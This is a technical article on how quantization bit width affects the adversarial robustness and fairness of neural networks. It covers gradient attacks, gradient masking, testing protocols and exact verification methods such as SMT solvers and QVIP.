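### Flat accuracy and changing robustness

In the 2020 experiment, accuracy and robust accuracy rise together from 6 to 9 bits. But accuracy barely changed with bit width when Zhang and colleagues used quantization-aware training to train digit classifiers with three architectures at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits. All twelve networks had accuracies between 96.8% and 97.6%. One architecture scored 97.36% at 4 bits and 97.35% at 10, so accuracy alone is no reason to use the extra six bits.

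Robustness can be a reason to use more bits even when accuracy barely changes. At a given attack distance, networks with more bits were generally robust on more images. For the smallest architecture, Zhang and colleagues also computed the largest distance at which the network was still robust on each image. This distance averaged 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits, while accuracy differed by only 0.28 points.

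These averages cover only the images that the solver finished within two hours, which were 59 out of 100 at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits. Some other comparisons are even less balanced. For the architecture with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, at a distance of 10 grey levels, the solver decided 28% of the 6-bit cases and all of the 8-bit ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each width, so rounding may not explain the whole difference.

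They contrast their finding with the 2020 study, writing that more bits greatly improve robustness under quantization-aware training but not under post-training quantization. The 2020 figures don't support the second half of that claim, since robust accuracy rose from 69.7% to 91.4% under post-training quantization. The robustness of individual images did not change monotonically with bit width, but their study reports only overall rates, so it cannot show whether this also happens with quantization-aware training.

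Studies of other kinds of disturbance also find that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, though none of them proves robustness exactly. *Recti-Q* (2026) tested image classifiers after 4-bit post-training quantization. Their accuracy hardly changed on ordinary ImageNet photographs but fell substantially on corrupted images and on images in a different style, such as drawings.

The direction of the change is not predictable either. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares how much noise 8-bit and 4-bit image classifiers tolerate. Two pairs of networks with similar accuracies gave opposite results. In one pair, with accuracies of 87.3% and 86.8%, the 8-bit network tolerated more noise (0.452 against 0.281 on the study's scale). In the other, with accuracies of 87.2% and 86.5%, the 4-bit network tolerated slightly more (0.031 against 0.024).

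Language models that write code show a similar pattern. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested four model families in three sizes, under five levels of random noise and one attack that changes whole sentences. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered ordinary performance by 0.36% on average, and quantizing to 4 bits lowered it by 1.19%. But the 4-bit models were often more robust, though this varied between models.

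### The largest gender gap in a grade predictor

Accuracy can miss properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, from 0 to 100, using gender, the parents' education, the type of lunch plan and whether the student took a preparation course. Among the 1,000 students in the data, girls averaged 63.63 points and boys 68.73, so the network could learn to use gender to predict scores.

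They asked how far the prediction could change if only the student's gender changed. Take two students $s$ and $t$ who are identical in every other feature. The network $f$ satisfies a fairness limit $\beta$ if, for every such pair,

$$|f(s) - f(t)| \le \beta.$$

To find the smallest limit that holds, they raised $\beta$ until the solver could no longer find a pair that violated it.

| Bits | Mean test error (points) | Largest gender gap (points) |
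|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The gap shrinks or stays the same with each added bit, while the test error shows no such pattern. The error is lowest at 7 bits, perhaps because the network went through quantization-aware training at that width, so an engineer who chose by error alone would pick 7 bits. The 10-bit network has the highest error and one of the two smallest gaps.

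The values at the two narrowest widths are uncertain. In a 2019 preprint, Giacobbe and colleagues give 21 points at both 6 and 7 bits, and the text of the published paper still describes the range as 15 to 21. The gap never grows with added bits in either version, but only the published version shows a clear improvement from 6 to 7 bits.

The test error doesn't reveal the problem because it is an average over real students, while the gap is a maximum over all possible pairs. The students in the worst pair may have an unusual combination of features, and such students would barely affect an average. Even the smallest gap, 15 points, is about three times the difference between the average scores of girls and boys. These results come from one network, so they don't establish that worst-case gaps always shrink with more bits.

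### Forms a requirement can take

A requirement can set a minimum rate, name particular inputs, forbid new failures or limit the worst case. Applied to the digit classifier and the grade predictor, these forms lead to different widths:

| Requirement | Narrowest width that meets it, from 6 to 10 bits |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 90% | 7 |
| Robust accuracy of at least 90% | 9 |
| Accuracy and robust accuracy both within 3 points of the real-valued network | 8 |
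| Every image that is robust in the real-valued network stays robust | none |
| Gender gap of at most 15 points | 9 |

**A minimum rate** suits applications where failures on different inputs are equally costly. It can be a fixed number or a tolerance relative to the original. *ORBITAL* (2026), a method for compressing networks that interpret brain signals, uses two tolerances. Its candidates are models of different sizes, but the same rule works for bit widths. If $A_c(b)$ and $A_r(b)$ are accuracy and robust accuracy at $b$ bits, and $A_c$ and $A_r$ are those of the original, a width is acceptable if

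$$A_c(b) \ge A_c - \delta_c \quad\text{and}\quad A_r(b) \ge A_r - \delta_r.$$

If both tolerances were 3 points, the digit classifier would meet the accuracy condition at 7 bits but the robustness condition only at 8. The requirement should also specify how to count inputs that a verifier cannot decide. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice. With 56 of 300 images undecided, this would have put robust accuracy below 90% at every width.

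The particular network also has to meet the threshold, because a width that was enough for one network is weak evidence about another. At 6 bits, Giacobbe and colleagues proved that a larger convolutional classifier was robust on 99% of the tested images, compared with 69.7% for the smaller network. At 7 bits and above, the solver finished none of the larger network's cases, so they could have shown that it met a robustness requirement only at 6 bits.

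**A list of inputs that must hold** suits cases where particular mistakes are unacceptable. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) tests a network that recognizes vowels in 5 by 5 pixel images. Every image whose pixels are all within 80 grey levels of an ideal letter A must still score highest as an A. The network failed this test with 16-bit numbers that had 8 bits after the binary point, and the verifier produced an image that broke the rule. The paper also sets requirements for an iris classifier around a typical flower of each species, in nine sizes from 1% to 50% of the input range. Testing several sizes shows how much variation the network can tolerate, rather than only whether it passes at one size.

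**No new failures** means that every input on which the original is robust must stay robust after quantization. This is stricter than requiring an equal rate. The 10-bit digit classifier has the same robust accuracy as the real-valued network, but it fails this requirement because of one image. But the requirement allows every failure that the original already had, which at 10 bits would be 20 images. It therefore makes sense only if the original is good enough, or if it is combined with a minimum rate.

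**A worst-case bound** limits the largest harm over all permitted inputs, as with the gender gap. It is important to say what the worst case ranges over. The gender gap is the worst case over students for one particular quantized network. *QuantiBias* instead considers the worst case over all the ways in which rounding could go. If rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, $\delta/2$, then to a first approximation it can shift the margin $m$ by up to

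$$\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\|\nabla_W m\|_1,$$

where the last factor adds up how strongly each weight influences the margin, ignoring signs. A margin larger than this is safe under any rounding.

Such a guarantee can require many more bits. If a million weights have equal influence and independent rounding errors spread evenly over one step, the worst possible shift is about 1,700 times the typical one. Each added bit halves the step, so covering the worst case instead of three times the typical shift takes about nine more bits. A deployed network has only one set of rounding errors, which the engineer knows, so checking that network against all permitted inputs is usually more useful than guarding against every possible rounding.

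*QuantiBias* concludes that no single bit width is safe for all behaviors and that each behavior needs its own minimum. An engineer can safely use the largest of these minimums if every property is monotonic, but otherwise that width may not satisfy them all. Suppose the digit classifier needs a robust accuracy of 90% and must also be robust on one of the images that are safe at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10. The narrowest width that reaches 90% is 9 bits, and the narrowest that protects the image is at most 7. The larger of the two is 9 bits, where the image is attackable. No width from 6 to 10 bits meets both requirements, because only 9 and 10 bits reach 90%.

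## Testing with attacks at each bit width

The robustness figures for the digit classifier came from an exact solver, but such solvers are too slow for most networks, so engineers usually search for attacks instead. A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust there, because a better search might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true value. The gap between the measured and true values can differ between bit widths, so a network may look more robust at some width only because the search works badly there.

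### How the attacks work

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss $J(x, y)$ measures how poorly the network's scores for input $x$ fit the correct class $y$, and its gradient shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and moves every pixel by the full allowed distance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right).$$

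If the loss is far from linear over that distance, the step can miss an attack or go past it. An iterated attack takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$, the attack puts it back at the limit:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\left(x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_n, y)\right)\right).$$

Rounding often leaves a quantized network without a useful gradient, so attackers use the straight-through estimator, a method from quantization-aware training that ignores the rounding step when computing the gradient.

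Other attacks need only the network's output scores. ZOO (zeroth order optimization) changes one pixel by a small amount $h$ in both directions and estimates the slope from the difference:

$$\frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $g$ is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce and $e_i$ picks out pixel $i$. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all pixels at once in random directions and averages over many such trials. An attacker can also find an attack on one version of a network and try it on another.

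### How rounding hides attacks

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are zero or misleading, so attacks that rely on them fail even though the network is vulnerable. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and the margin $m(x) = 0.6 - r(x)$, where $r$ rounds to the nearest quarter. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 0.1, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 0.15.

1. An attack exists at $x = 0.65$, because 0.65 rounds to 0.75 and the margin becomes −0.15.
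2. Small changes around 0.5 still round to 0.5, so the true gradient is exactly 0.
3. The sign of 0 is 0, so a gradient attack leaves the input where it is.
4. The search finds nothing, and the tester records the input as robust.

ZOO with $h = 0.01$ fails in the same way, because 0.49 and 0.51 both round to 0.5. Near a rounding boundary, it instead overestimates the slope. At $x = 0.62$, it compares 0.61, which rounds to 0.5, with 0.63, which rounds to 0.75, and estimates a slope of 12.5 for $r$, although the average slope of $r$ is 1.

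The straight-through estimator solves this example. It treats $r$ as having a slope of 1, so the attacker raises $x$ and reaches 0.65. But it can fail when an attack exists only because of rounding. Suppose the margin is

$$m(x) = 0.15 - \left(r(x + 0.1) - r(x)\right).$$

Without rounding, the margin is 0.05 for every input, so the real-valued network is robust everywhere. With rounding, the margin is 0.15 at $x = 0.5$ but −0.10 at $x = 0.55$, where 0.65 rounds up and 0.55 rounds down. The estimator gives the two rounded terms slopes of 1 and −1, which cancel, so the estimated gradient is zero and doesn't point toward the attack.

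### Attacks missed on the digit classifier

Giacobbe and colleagues ran an iterated gradient attack on the 244 images for which they had exact results, so the attacks it missed can be counted. The counts below again come from the paper's percentages.

| Bits | Not robust | Missed by the attack | True robust accuracy | Robust accuracy measured by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74 | 3 | 69.7% | 70.9% |
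| 7 | 33 | 4 | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 27 | 2 | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| 9 | 21 | 2 | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 21 | 0 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

The attack missed 4 of the 33 images at 7 bits, or 12% (the paper's text gives 10%), and none at 10 bits. The true miss rate at 7 bits is probably much higher, because only 13 of the 33 images seem to have needed an attack, and the attack missed 4 of those. Counting only such images, it missed 11 of 37 at 6 to 9 bits combined and none of 10 at 10 bits.

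The missed attacks also change the shape of the curve. True robust accuracy is the same at 9 and 10 bits, but the attack alone would show a drop from 92.2% to 91.4% when the tenth bit is added. An engineer could mistake this drop for evidence that the extra bit made the network less robust. The images that were robust at 7 bits and attackable at 9 and 10 do show a loss of robustness, because the solver proved those results.

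### Networks with 1 to 4 bits

Masking is much stronger at very small widths. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained separate image classifiers with 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits and compared them with a 32-bit network. They quantized either the weights alone or both the weights and the activations, but always left the first and last layers at full precision. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, when both were quantized:

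| Attack | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| FGSM | 66% | 19% | 17% | 18% | 12% |
| Iterated gradient attack | 66% | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| SPSA | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 11% | 6% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
| ZOO | 56% | 83% | 76% | 73% | 0% |

FGSM, the iterated attack and SPSA could all change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and uses gradients to look for the smallest change that works. ZOO does the same with estimated gradients.

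Judged by FGSM alone, the 1-bit network is more than five times as robust as the 32-bit one. Most of this advantage is masking, since SPSA lowers its accuracy from 66% to 16% at the same distance. The iterated attack does no better than FGSM at 1 bit, which is another warning sign, because repeated steps should help. (It was also weaker than it could have been. It took 100 steps of 0.0003, so a pixel reached the limit only if it moved in the same direction every time.)

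The ZOO results show the masking even more clearly. At 2 bits, ZOO lowers accuracy only from 87% to 83%, while SPSA fools the network on every tested image. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every image at every width. They conclude that rounding the activations causes the masking. This makes sense because rounding a weight changes the slopes of the network's response to its input but doesn't create flat steps in it.

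They credit the straight-through estimator for the success of the Carlini-Wagner attack. That can't be the whole explanation, since their FGSM and iterated attacks use the same estimator and still fail at 1 bit. Unlike those attacks, Carlini-Wagner has no fixed distance limit and works directly on the gap between class scores. The other two use a loss whose gradient shrinks toward zero when the network is very confident.

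The 1-bit network may have some real advantage. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, accuracy under the SPSA attack was 40%, 14%, 7% and 4% at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, compared with 1% at 32 bits. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the 1-bit network's accuracy to 6%, but its successful changes to the images were about 60% larger than those on the 32-bit network. Either the 1-bit network really tolerates larger changes, or the attack is worse at finding small ones. Bernhard and colleagues suspect that the attack's loss is hard to optimize, which would favor the second explanation.

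The bump at 3 bits under the iterated attack, where accuracy goes from 6% to 11% and back to 6%, is weak evidence that robustness changes non-monotonically with bit width. The bump disappears under SPSA, and the study reports no repeated training runs that would show how much networks of the same width differ. The choice of test images probably didn't cause the bump, since the sampling error with 1,000 images is only about one percentage point.

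### Attacks carried over from another width

A tester might want to save time by finding attacks once and replaying them at every width. The transfer results from Bernhard and colleagues show how misleading this can be. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for SPSA attacks, with weights and activations both quantized:

| Attack found on | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
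| 1 bit | 16% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| 2 bits | 72% | 0% | 57% | 39% | 57% |
| 32 bits | 64% | 28% | 38% | 23% | 0% |

Attacks found on the 2-bit network leave the 3-bit network with 57% accuracy, but attacks found on the 3-bit network itself reduce its accuracy to 0%. Attacks found on the 32-bit network also wrongly make the 3-bit network look more robust than the 2-bit and 4-bit networks. Accuracy under these attacks is 28% at 2 bits, 38% at 3 bits and 23% at 4 bits, while attacks found on each network itself reduce all three to 0%.

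Bernhard and colleagues give two reasons for the poor transfer between bit widths. Rounding can map the original and the attacked value to the same level, which erases the attack. The gradients of networks at different widths are also nearly perpendicular, so a change that raises the loss at one width may do little at another. But they trained each network separately, which can also change the gradients. Most attacks carried over from the real-valued digit classifier to its quantized versions, which share its trained weights. The two studies use different images and widths, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of separate training.

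Replayed attacks are still useful as a check for gradient masking. FGSM attacks generated on the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network reduced the 1-bit network's accuracy to 58%, while FGSM run directly on the 1-bit network reduced it to 66%. On SVHN the figures were 63% and 78%. An attacker with full access to the 1-bit network should do at least as well as one without access, so the 1-bit network's gradients must be misleading.

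Because attacks transfer poorly between the networks, Bernhard and colleagues tried using all five together as a defense. The group gave an answer only when at least four networks agreed for CIFAR-10, or all five for SVHN. It answered on 87% of ordinary images. It blocked or correctly classified 60% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks from the 32-bit CIFAR-10 network, but only 41% of the SPSA attacks. They acknowledge that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows how it works and can search for a change that fools the whole group.

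### When fewer bits seem to help

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that the effect of bit width depends on how far the attacker can move the input. They trained digit classifiers with 100 hidden neurons and weights of 1 to 10 bits, attacked them with FGSM at many distances, and averaged five training runs. More bits gave higher accuracy against very small changes, but fewer bits were better against larger ones, and 1-bit weights were best. The two effects balanced at a distance of 0.01, which they call the critical attack strength.

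This helps reconcile their result with the exact one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels. Giacobbe and colleagues allowed changes of only one or two grey levels. More bits should help against changes that small, by this account, and their overall robust accuracy did rise with added bits.

Gorsline and colleagues explain the advantage of fewer bits geometrically. More precise weights let a network draw boundaries closer to the training examples. In their model, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is about

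$$\bar\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{2^{\,q + 1/2}\, n^{3/2}},$$

where $q$ is the number of weight bits and $n$ the number of inputs. Each added bit halves this distance. The formula is pessimistic, because it assumes that the network divides the input space about as finely as its weights allow. The trained digit classifiers tolerated much larger changes than the model predicts.

Averaging five runs makes it less likely that random differences in training explain the result, but FGSM is too weak an attack to show that fewer bits improve robustness. Gorsline and colleagues mention masking as a possible reason why the networks with the common ReLU activation did best. They also trained networks to separate two interlocking spirals. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell to about 0% and then rose again, because a large step carried points through the wrong class's region and back into their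 own. A stronger attacker can still make every smaller change, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the allowed distance. A rising curve proves that the attack missed changes that would have fooled the network.

The advantage of 1-bit weights also doesn't appear on CIFAR-10. Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights and attacked with FGSM at a distance of 0.03, well above the critical strength for digits. Accuracy under attack was 11%, 18%, 18% and 19% at 1 to 4 bits, and 12% at 32 bits, so the 1-bit network did worst. Critical attack strength may depend on the images and the network, so an engineer can't use the digit result to choose a width for another task.

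Rounding the activations can either remove a disturbance or enlarge it. If values are rounded to the nearest quarter, moving one from 0.55 to 0.58 has no effect because both round to 0.5. Moving it from 0.61 to 0.64 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.75, which is about eight times the original change. According to Bernhard and colleagues, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) observed both effects in *Defensive Quantization* and found that the outcome depended on the size of the disturbance and the number of bits. An enlarged disturbance is more likely to cross a rounding boundary in the next layer, where it can grow again. According to Gorsline and colleagues, Lin, Gan and Han proposed limiting how much the network amplifies such changes.

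### Random rounding and random noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, also found more robustness with coarser rounding, but they rounded the input image at random. Their networks process an image over eight time steps, with neurons that send binary pulses. At each step, they randomly round every pixel up or down to a multiple of $1/N$. With $N = 2$, one CIFAR-10 network kept 6.4% accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack, compared with 0% without rounding, but its accuracy without an attack fell from 90.9% to 87.4%. Increasing $N$ to 8 brought accuracy under every attack close to zero.

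Part of this robustness may be masking. The study also used APGD, a version of the iterated attack that adjusts its step size and is usually stronger. On an adversarially trained network without random rounding, ten steps of APGD left 14.6% accuracy and ten ordinary steps left 17.2%, as expected. With random rounding, APGD was the weaker attack, leaving 34.4% accuracy compared with 24.9% for the ordinary attack. The random gradients seem to have disrupted APGD. An attacker can reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over many random roundings before each step.

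Liu and colleagues report accuracy under each of several attacks and the average across them. Their best CIFAR-10 network averaged 34.1%, but its accuracy under the 50-step attack was only 26.6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, since an attacker would choose the attack that works best. The results support a tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and robustness when inputs are rounded randomly, but they can't confirm the older findings about weight and activation width.

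Non-monotonic results can occur without gradient attacks. The opposite results for 4 and 8 bits in the 2025 thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* come from random noise added to the activations, which needs no gradient, so masking can't affect them. The figures give the noise level at which accuracy falls halfway to guessing. A fuller set of them shows that the order depends on the scaling of the activations as well as the architecture:

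| Network | Activation scaling | 4 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Adjusted while running | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.154 |
| VGG-11 | Fixed, factor 1 | 0.177 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| VGG-11 | Fixed, factor 2 | 0.230 | 0.222 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18 | Adjusted while running | 0.281 | 0.452 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed, factor 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.526 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed, factor 1 | 0.605 | 0.557 | 0.495 |

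With a fixed scaling factor of 1, the 8-bit VGG-11 tolerates more noise than either the 4-bit or the 32-bit version. But scaling matters more than width here. Changing it raises the 8-bit VGG-11's noise tolerance from 0.024 to 0.222, but lowers its ordinary accuracy by about ten points. Adding noise during training matters even more, and raised the full-precision VGG-11's tolerance from 0.154 to 2.957. These results are for random noise, which is much easier to withstand than a change chosen by an attacker, so they don't show which width is safer under attack.

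### A test protocol

A useful test has to separate the effect of bit width from differences in the images, the training and the strength of the attack.

1. **Use the same inputs at every width.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 images lose robustness when a bit is removed and 30 gain it. The net loss of 20 has a standard error of about 9. If each width had its own 1,000 images and about 60% were robust, the standard error would be about 22, too large to detect the loss.

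2. **Test every candidate width.** A pass at 6 and 8 bits doesn't guarantee one at 7. Keep the scaling, the rounding rule and the set of quantized layers fixed, or treat each combination as a separate candidate.

3. **Run the attacks on the exact network that will be used.** Include an iterated attack with the straight-through estimator, several random starting points and steps large enough to reach the distance limit. Add SPSA, then replay the attacks found at other widths. If the network takes 8-bit images, round each attacked image to valid pixel values before counting it as a success.

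4. **Check for masking.** The iterated attack should beat FGSM, and direct attacks should beat replayed ones. Accuracy should never rise with the allowed distance, and it should approach zero when the distance is very large. If any check fails, strengthen the attack before comparing widths.

5. **Count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it.** Averaging over attacks gives too high a figure. Even the lowest accuracy under any single attack can be too high, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

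6. **Repeat with several training seeds.** A seed sets the random choices made in training. For post-training quantization, train one network per seed, round it to every width and compare the widths within each seed. If an added bit had no real effect, all five of five seeds would show a drop about 3% of the time. For quantization-aware training, train every width with every seed, because two networks of the same width can also differ. If only one trained network will ship, test that one too, since an average over seeds may hide its particular weaknesses.

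## Proving robustness at a given bit width

Bit-exact verification can prove that a quantized network is robust because it analyzes the network's integer computation for every allowed change to the input. A failed attack or a proof about the real-valued network is not enough. On the 7-bit digit classifier, the gradient attack missed 4 vulnerable images, and 16 images were robust in the real-valued network but not in the quantized one.

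### Writing the network as a formula

Giacobbe and colleagues published the first complete method for quantized networks with more than one bit. "Complete" means that, given enough time, the method either proves robustness or finds an attack. It works by asking whether an attack exists. For an image $a$ with class $c$, the question becomes a formula with three parts:

1. **The input is allowed.** Every pixel $y_i$ satisfies $|y_i - a_i| \le \varepsilon$.
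2. **Every neuron computes what the hardware computes.** With $\mathrm{ashr}$ for the arithmetic right shift, neuron $i$ obeys
$$s_i = \sum_j \bar w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad t_i = \bar b_i + \mathrm{ashr}(s_i, F), \qquad x_i = \mathrm{clamp}(t_i;\,0,\,2^F N).$$
3. **Some other class wins.** At least one output $z_j$ with $j \ne c$ is larger than $z_c$.

The unknowns are bit-vectors, which are integers with a fixed number of bits. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that make all three parts true. If it finds some, the pixel values among them are an attack. If it proves there are none, the network is robust at that image.

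The hand-built network with thresholds 4, 2 and 3 shows both outcomes for the input 3/2 with an allowed distance of 1. In Q2, where integers count quarters, the first part requires the input integer $a$ to lie between 2 and 10. The second part fixes the hidden neurons at 2, 3, 1 and 1, the top output at 8, and the bottom output at $a$. The third part requires $a > 8$, so the solver returns 9 or 10, which stand for the attacks 9/4 and 5/2. In Q3, the first part requires $a$ to lie between 4 and 20, and the top output is 24. The third part then requires $a > 24$, which contradicts the first, so no attack exists.

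The same approach covers other requirements. To bound the gender gap in the grade predictor, Giacobbe and colleagues put two copies of the network, one for each student, into a single formula and checked whether their predictions could differ by more than $\beta$ points.

In a real network, the sums make the formula large. Multiplying two $B$-bit numbers can take $2B$ bits, and adding up $k$ such products takes about $\log_2 k$ more. A neuron with 784 pixels as inputs at 8 bits therefore needs a 26-bit variable for its sum.

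### The order of the additions

Hardware usually adds the products to a running total one at a time. A formula that copies this has a chain of 783 additions for each neuron in the first layer, and each addition depends on the one before. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split each sum into two halves, split the halves again, and so on, which reduces the depth from 783 additions to 10. This balanced layout has just as many additions and gives the same total, because the order doesn't matter for integers that cannot overflow. It does matter to the solver. The table gives the median time per image for Boolector, with a limit of 16 hours:

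| Bits | Chain of additions | Balanced layout |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | timed out | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | timed out | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | timed out | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | timed out | 8 h 58 min |

The paper describes the time as roughly doubling with each added bit. The increase ranges from a factor of five between 6 and 7 bits to about 1.5 between 8 and 9. If the median is typical, checking 300 images on a machine that runs 14 checks at once takes less than seven hours at 6 bits and about eight days at 10 bits.

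Three other solvers failed on the 6-bit network even with the balanced layout. Z3 and Yices ran out of time, and CVC4 ran out of memory. But the best solver depends on how a tool builds the formula. In the experiments in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Yices was the fastest, sometimes a hundred times faster than Boolector.

### Bounding each neuron first

A solver has less work if it starts with the range of values each neuron can take. Interval analysis calculates these ranges layer by layer. For example, the Q2 neuron with input integers 3 and 5, weights 2 and 3, and bias 1 has a weighted sum of 21. If each input can vary by one unit either way, the sum can change by up to $2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 1 = 5$, so it lies between 16 and 26. After the shift it lies between 4 and 6, and after adding the bias, between 5 and 7.

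Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, use such ranges for two of their three simplifications:

- **Removing dead branches.** Clamping has three cases: the value is negative, too large or in between. If the range rules out a case, the formula can omit it. The neuron above is never negative, so it needs no check for that.
- **Using fewer bits.** If a sum always lies between −500 and 900, it fits in 11 bits, so the formula doesn't have to reserve the 27 bits that the general rule gives for 784 products at 8 bits.
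- **Reusing multiplications.** If one neuron needs $3x$ and another needs $6x$, the formula can shift the first result left by one bit and skip the second multiplication.

They tested a 6-bit digit classifier produced by quantization-aware training. The baseline is the balanced layout of 2020, which they ran with two SAT solvers, the programs that Boolector calls to solve the formula bit by bit:

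| Distance (grey levels) | Images | Solved by baseline with Lingeling | Solved by baseline with CaDiCaL | Solved with CaDiCaL and the simplifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time per solved image fell from almost two and a half hours with Lingeling to 47 minutes with CaDiCaL, and to 5 seconds with the simplifications. (The paper's table of times has no unit, but its totals imply seconds.) Changing the SAT solver therefore accounts for a factor of about three in the speed-up of "three orders of magnitude" that Henzinger and colleagues report. The medians understate the faster method's advantage, though, because they cover only solved images and the faster method also solved harder ones.

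Nearly all of the gain came from removing dead branches. Without that step, the method solved 88 of the 391 images instead of 318. When each of the other two simplifications was dropped in turn, it still solved 315 and 316. Results were weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images of the same size, where the method solved 87% of cases at distance 1 and 41% at distance 4.

Interval bounds can also prove robustness without a solver. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack exists. Computing these bounds takes little more work than running the network, but the ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons output the same value, between 2 and 4, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval analysis treats the two inputs as unrelated and gives a range from −2 to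 2. This extra width grows from layer to layer, so the test often fails on images that are robust.

Lechner and colleagues address this by training the network so that its ranges stay narrow. Their method, quantization-aware interval bound propagation, passes lower and upper bounds through every layer during training, including the rounding and clamping. The loss depends on these bounds, so the network learns weights that let it pass the simple test. The straight-through estimator supplies a gradient for the rounding steps.

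Lechner and colleagues' verifier is complete and runs entirely on graphics processors, which solver-based methods can't do. It can be complete because the inputs are integers. It can keep dividing an undecided region until only single images remain, and the bounds for a single image are exact. However, the developer has to train the network with their method from the start, and they note that low precision makes this training difficult. The method doesn't help someone who has already trained a network and wants to know which width is safe.

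### Switches instead of bits

The verifier QVIP, by Zhang and colleagues, replaces bit-vectors with integer linear programming, which looks for integers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Rounding and clamping are not linear, but together they form a staircase with one step for each value a neuron can output. QVIP gives each step $t$ a switch $v_t$ that is either 0 or 1. If $s$ is the neuron's scaled sum with its bias, the output $x$ obeys

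$$\sum_t v_t = 1, \qquad x = \sum_t t\,v_t, \qquad \sum_t \left(t - \tfrac12\right) v_t \;\le\; s \;<\; \sum_t \left(t + \tfrac12\right) v_t,$$

except that the lowest step has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The first equation turns on exactly one switch, and the inequalities make it the one for the step that contains $s$. For the Q2 neuron, $s = 21/4 + 1 = 6.25$. This lies between 5.5 and 6.5, so $v_6 = 1$ and the output is 6.

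An 8-bit neuron could need up to 256 switches, but interval analysis removes most of them. If each input of the Q2 neuron varies by one unit, $s$ lies between 5 and 7.5. The output, rounded to the nearest value, can only be 5, 6, 7 or 8, so four switches are enough.

Zhang and colleagues ran QVIP on the 6-bit benchmark of Henzinger and colleagues, with a limit of two hours per image. QVIP solved all 391 images, while the improved bit-vector method solved 315. On those 315 images, QVIP took 14 seconds in total and the bit-vector method took more than two hours.

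Henzinger and colleagues describe this benchmark network as having two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues list a single hidden layer of 64. The extra layer makes a large difference. On a 6-bit network with both layers, the bit-vector method solved 42% of the images at distance 1 and none at distance 3 or 4. QVIP solved 98% at distance 1 but only 20% at distance 4. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the results in the table above come from an easier network than the one Henzinger and colleagues describe.

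QVIP's times also show that verification doesn't always get slower as bits are added. The table gives the share of images it decided within two hours, with the average time for those images, on networks with two hidden layers. These runs used 28 processor threads:

| Distance (grey levels) | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% (277 s) | 96% (334 s) | 100% (0.3 s) | 100% (0.6 s) |
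| 4 | 45% (348 s) | 24% (974 s) | 100% (0.5 s) | 100% (0.9 s) |
| 10 | 33% (1,546 s) | 10% (1,137 s) | 100% (3 s) | 100% (1.6 s) |
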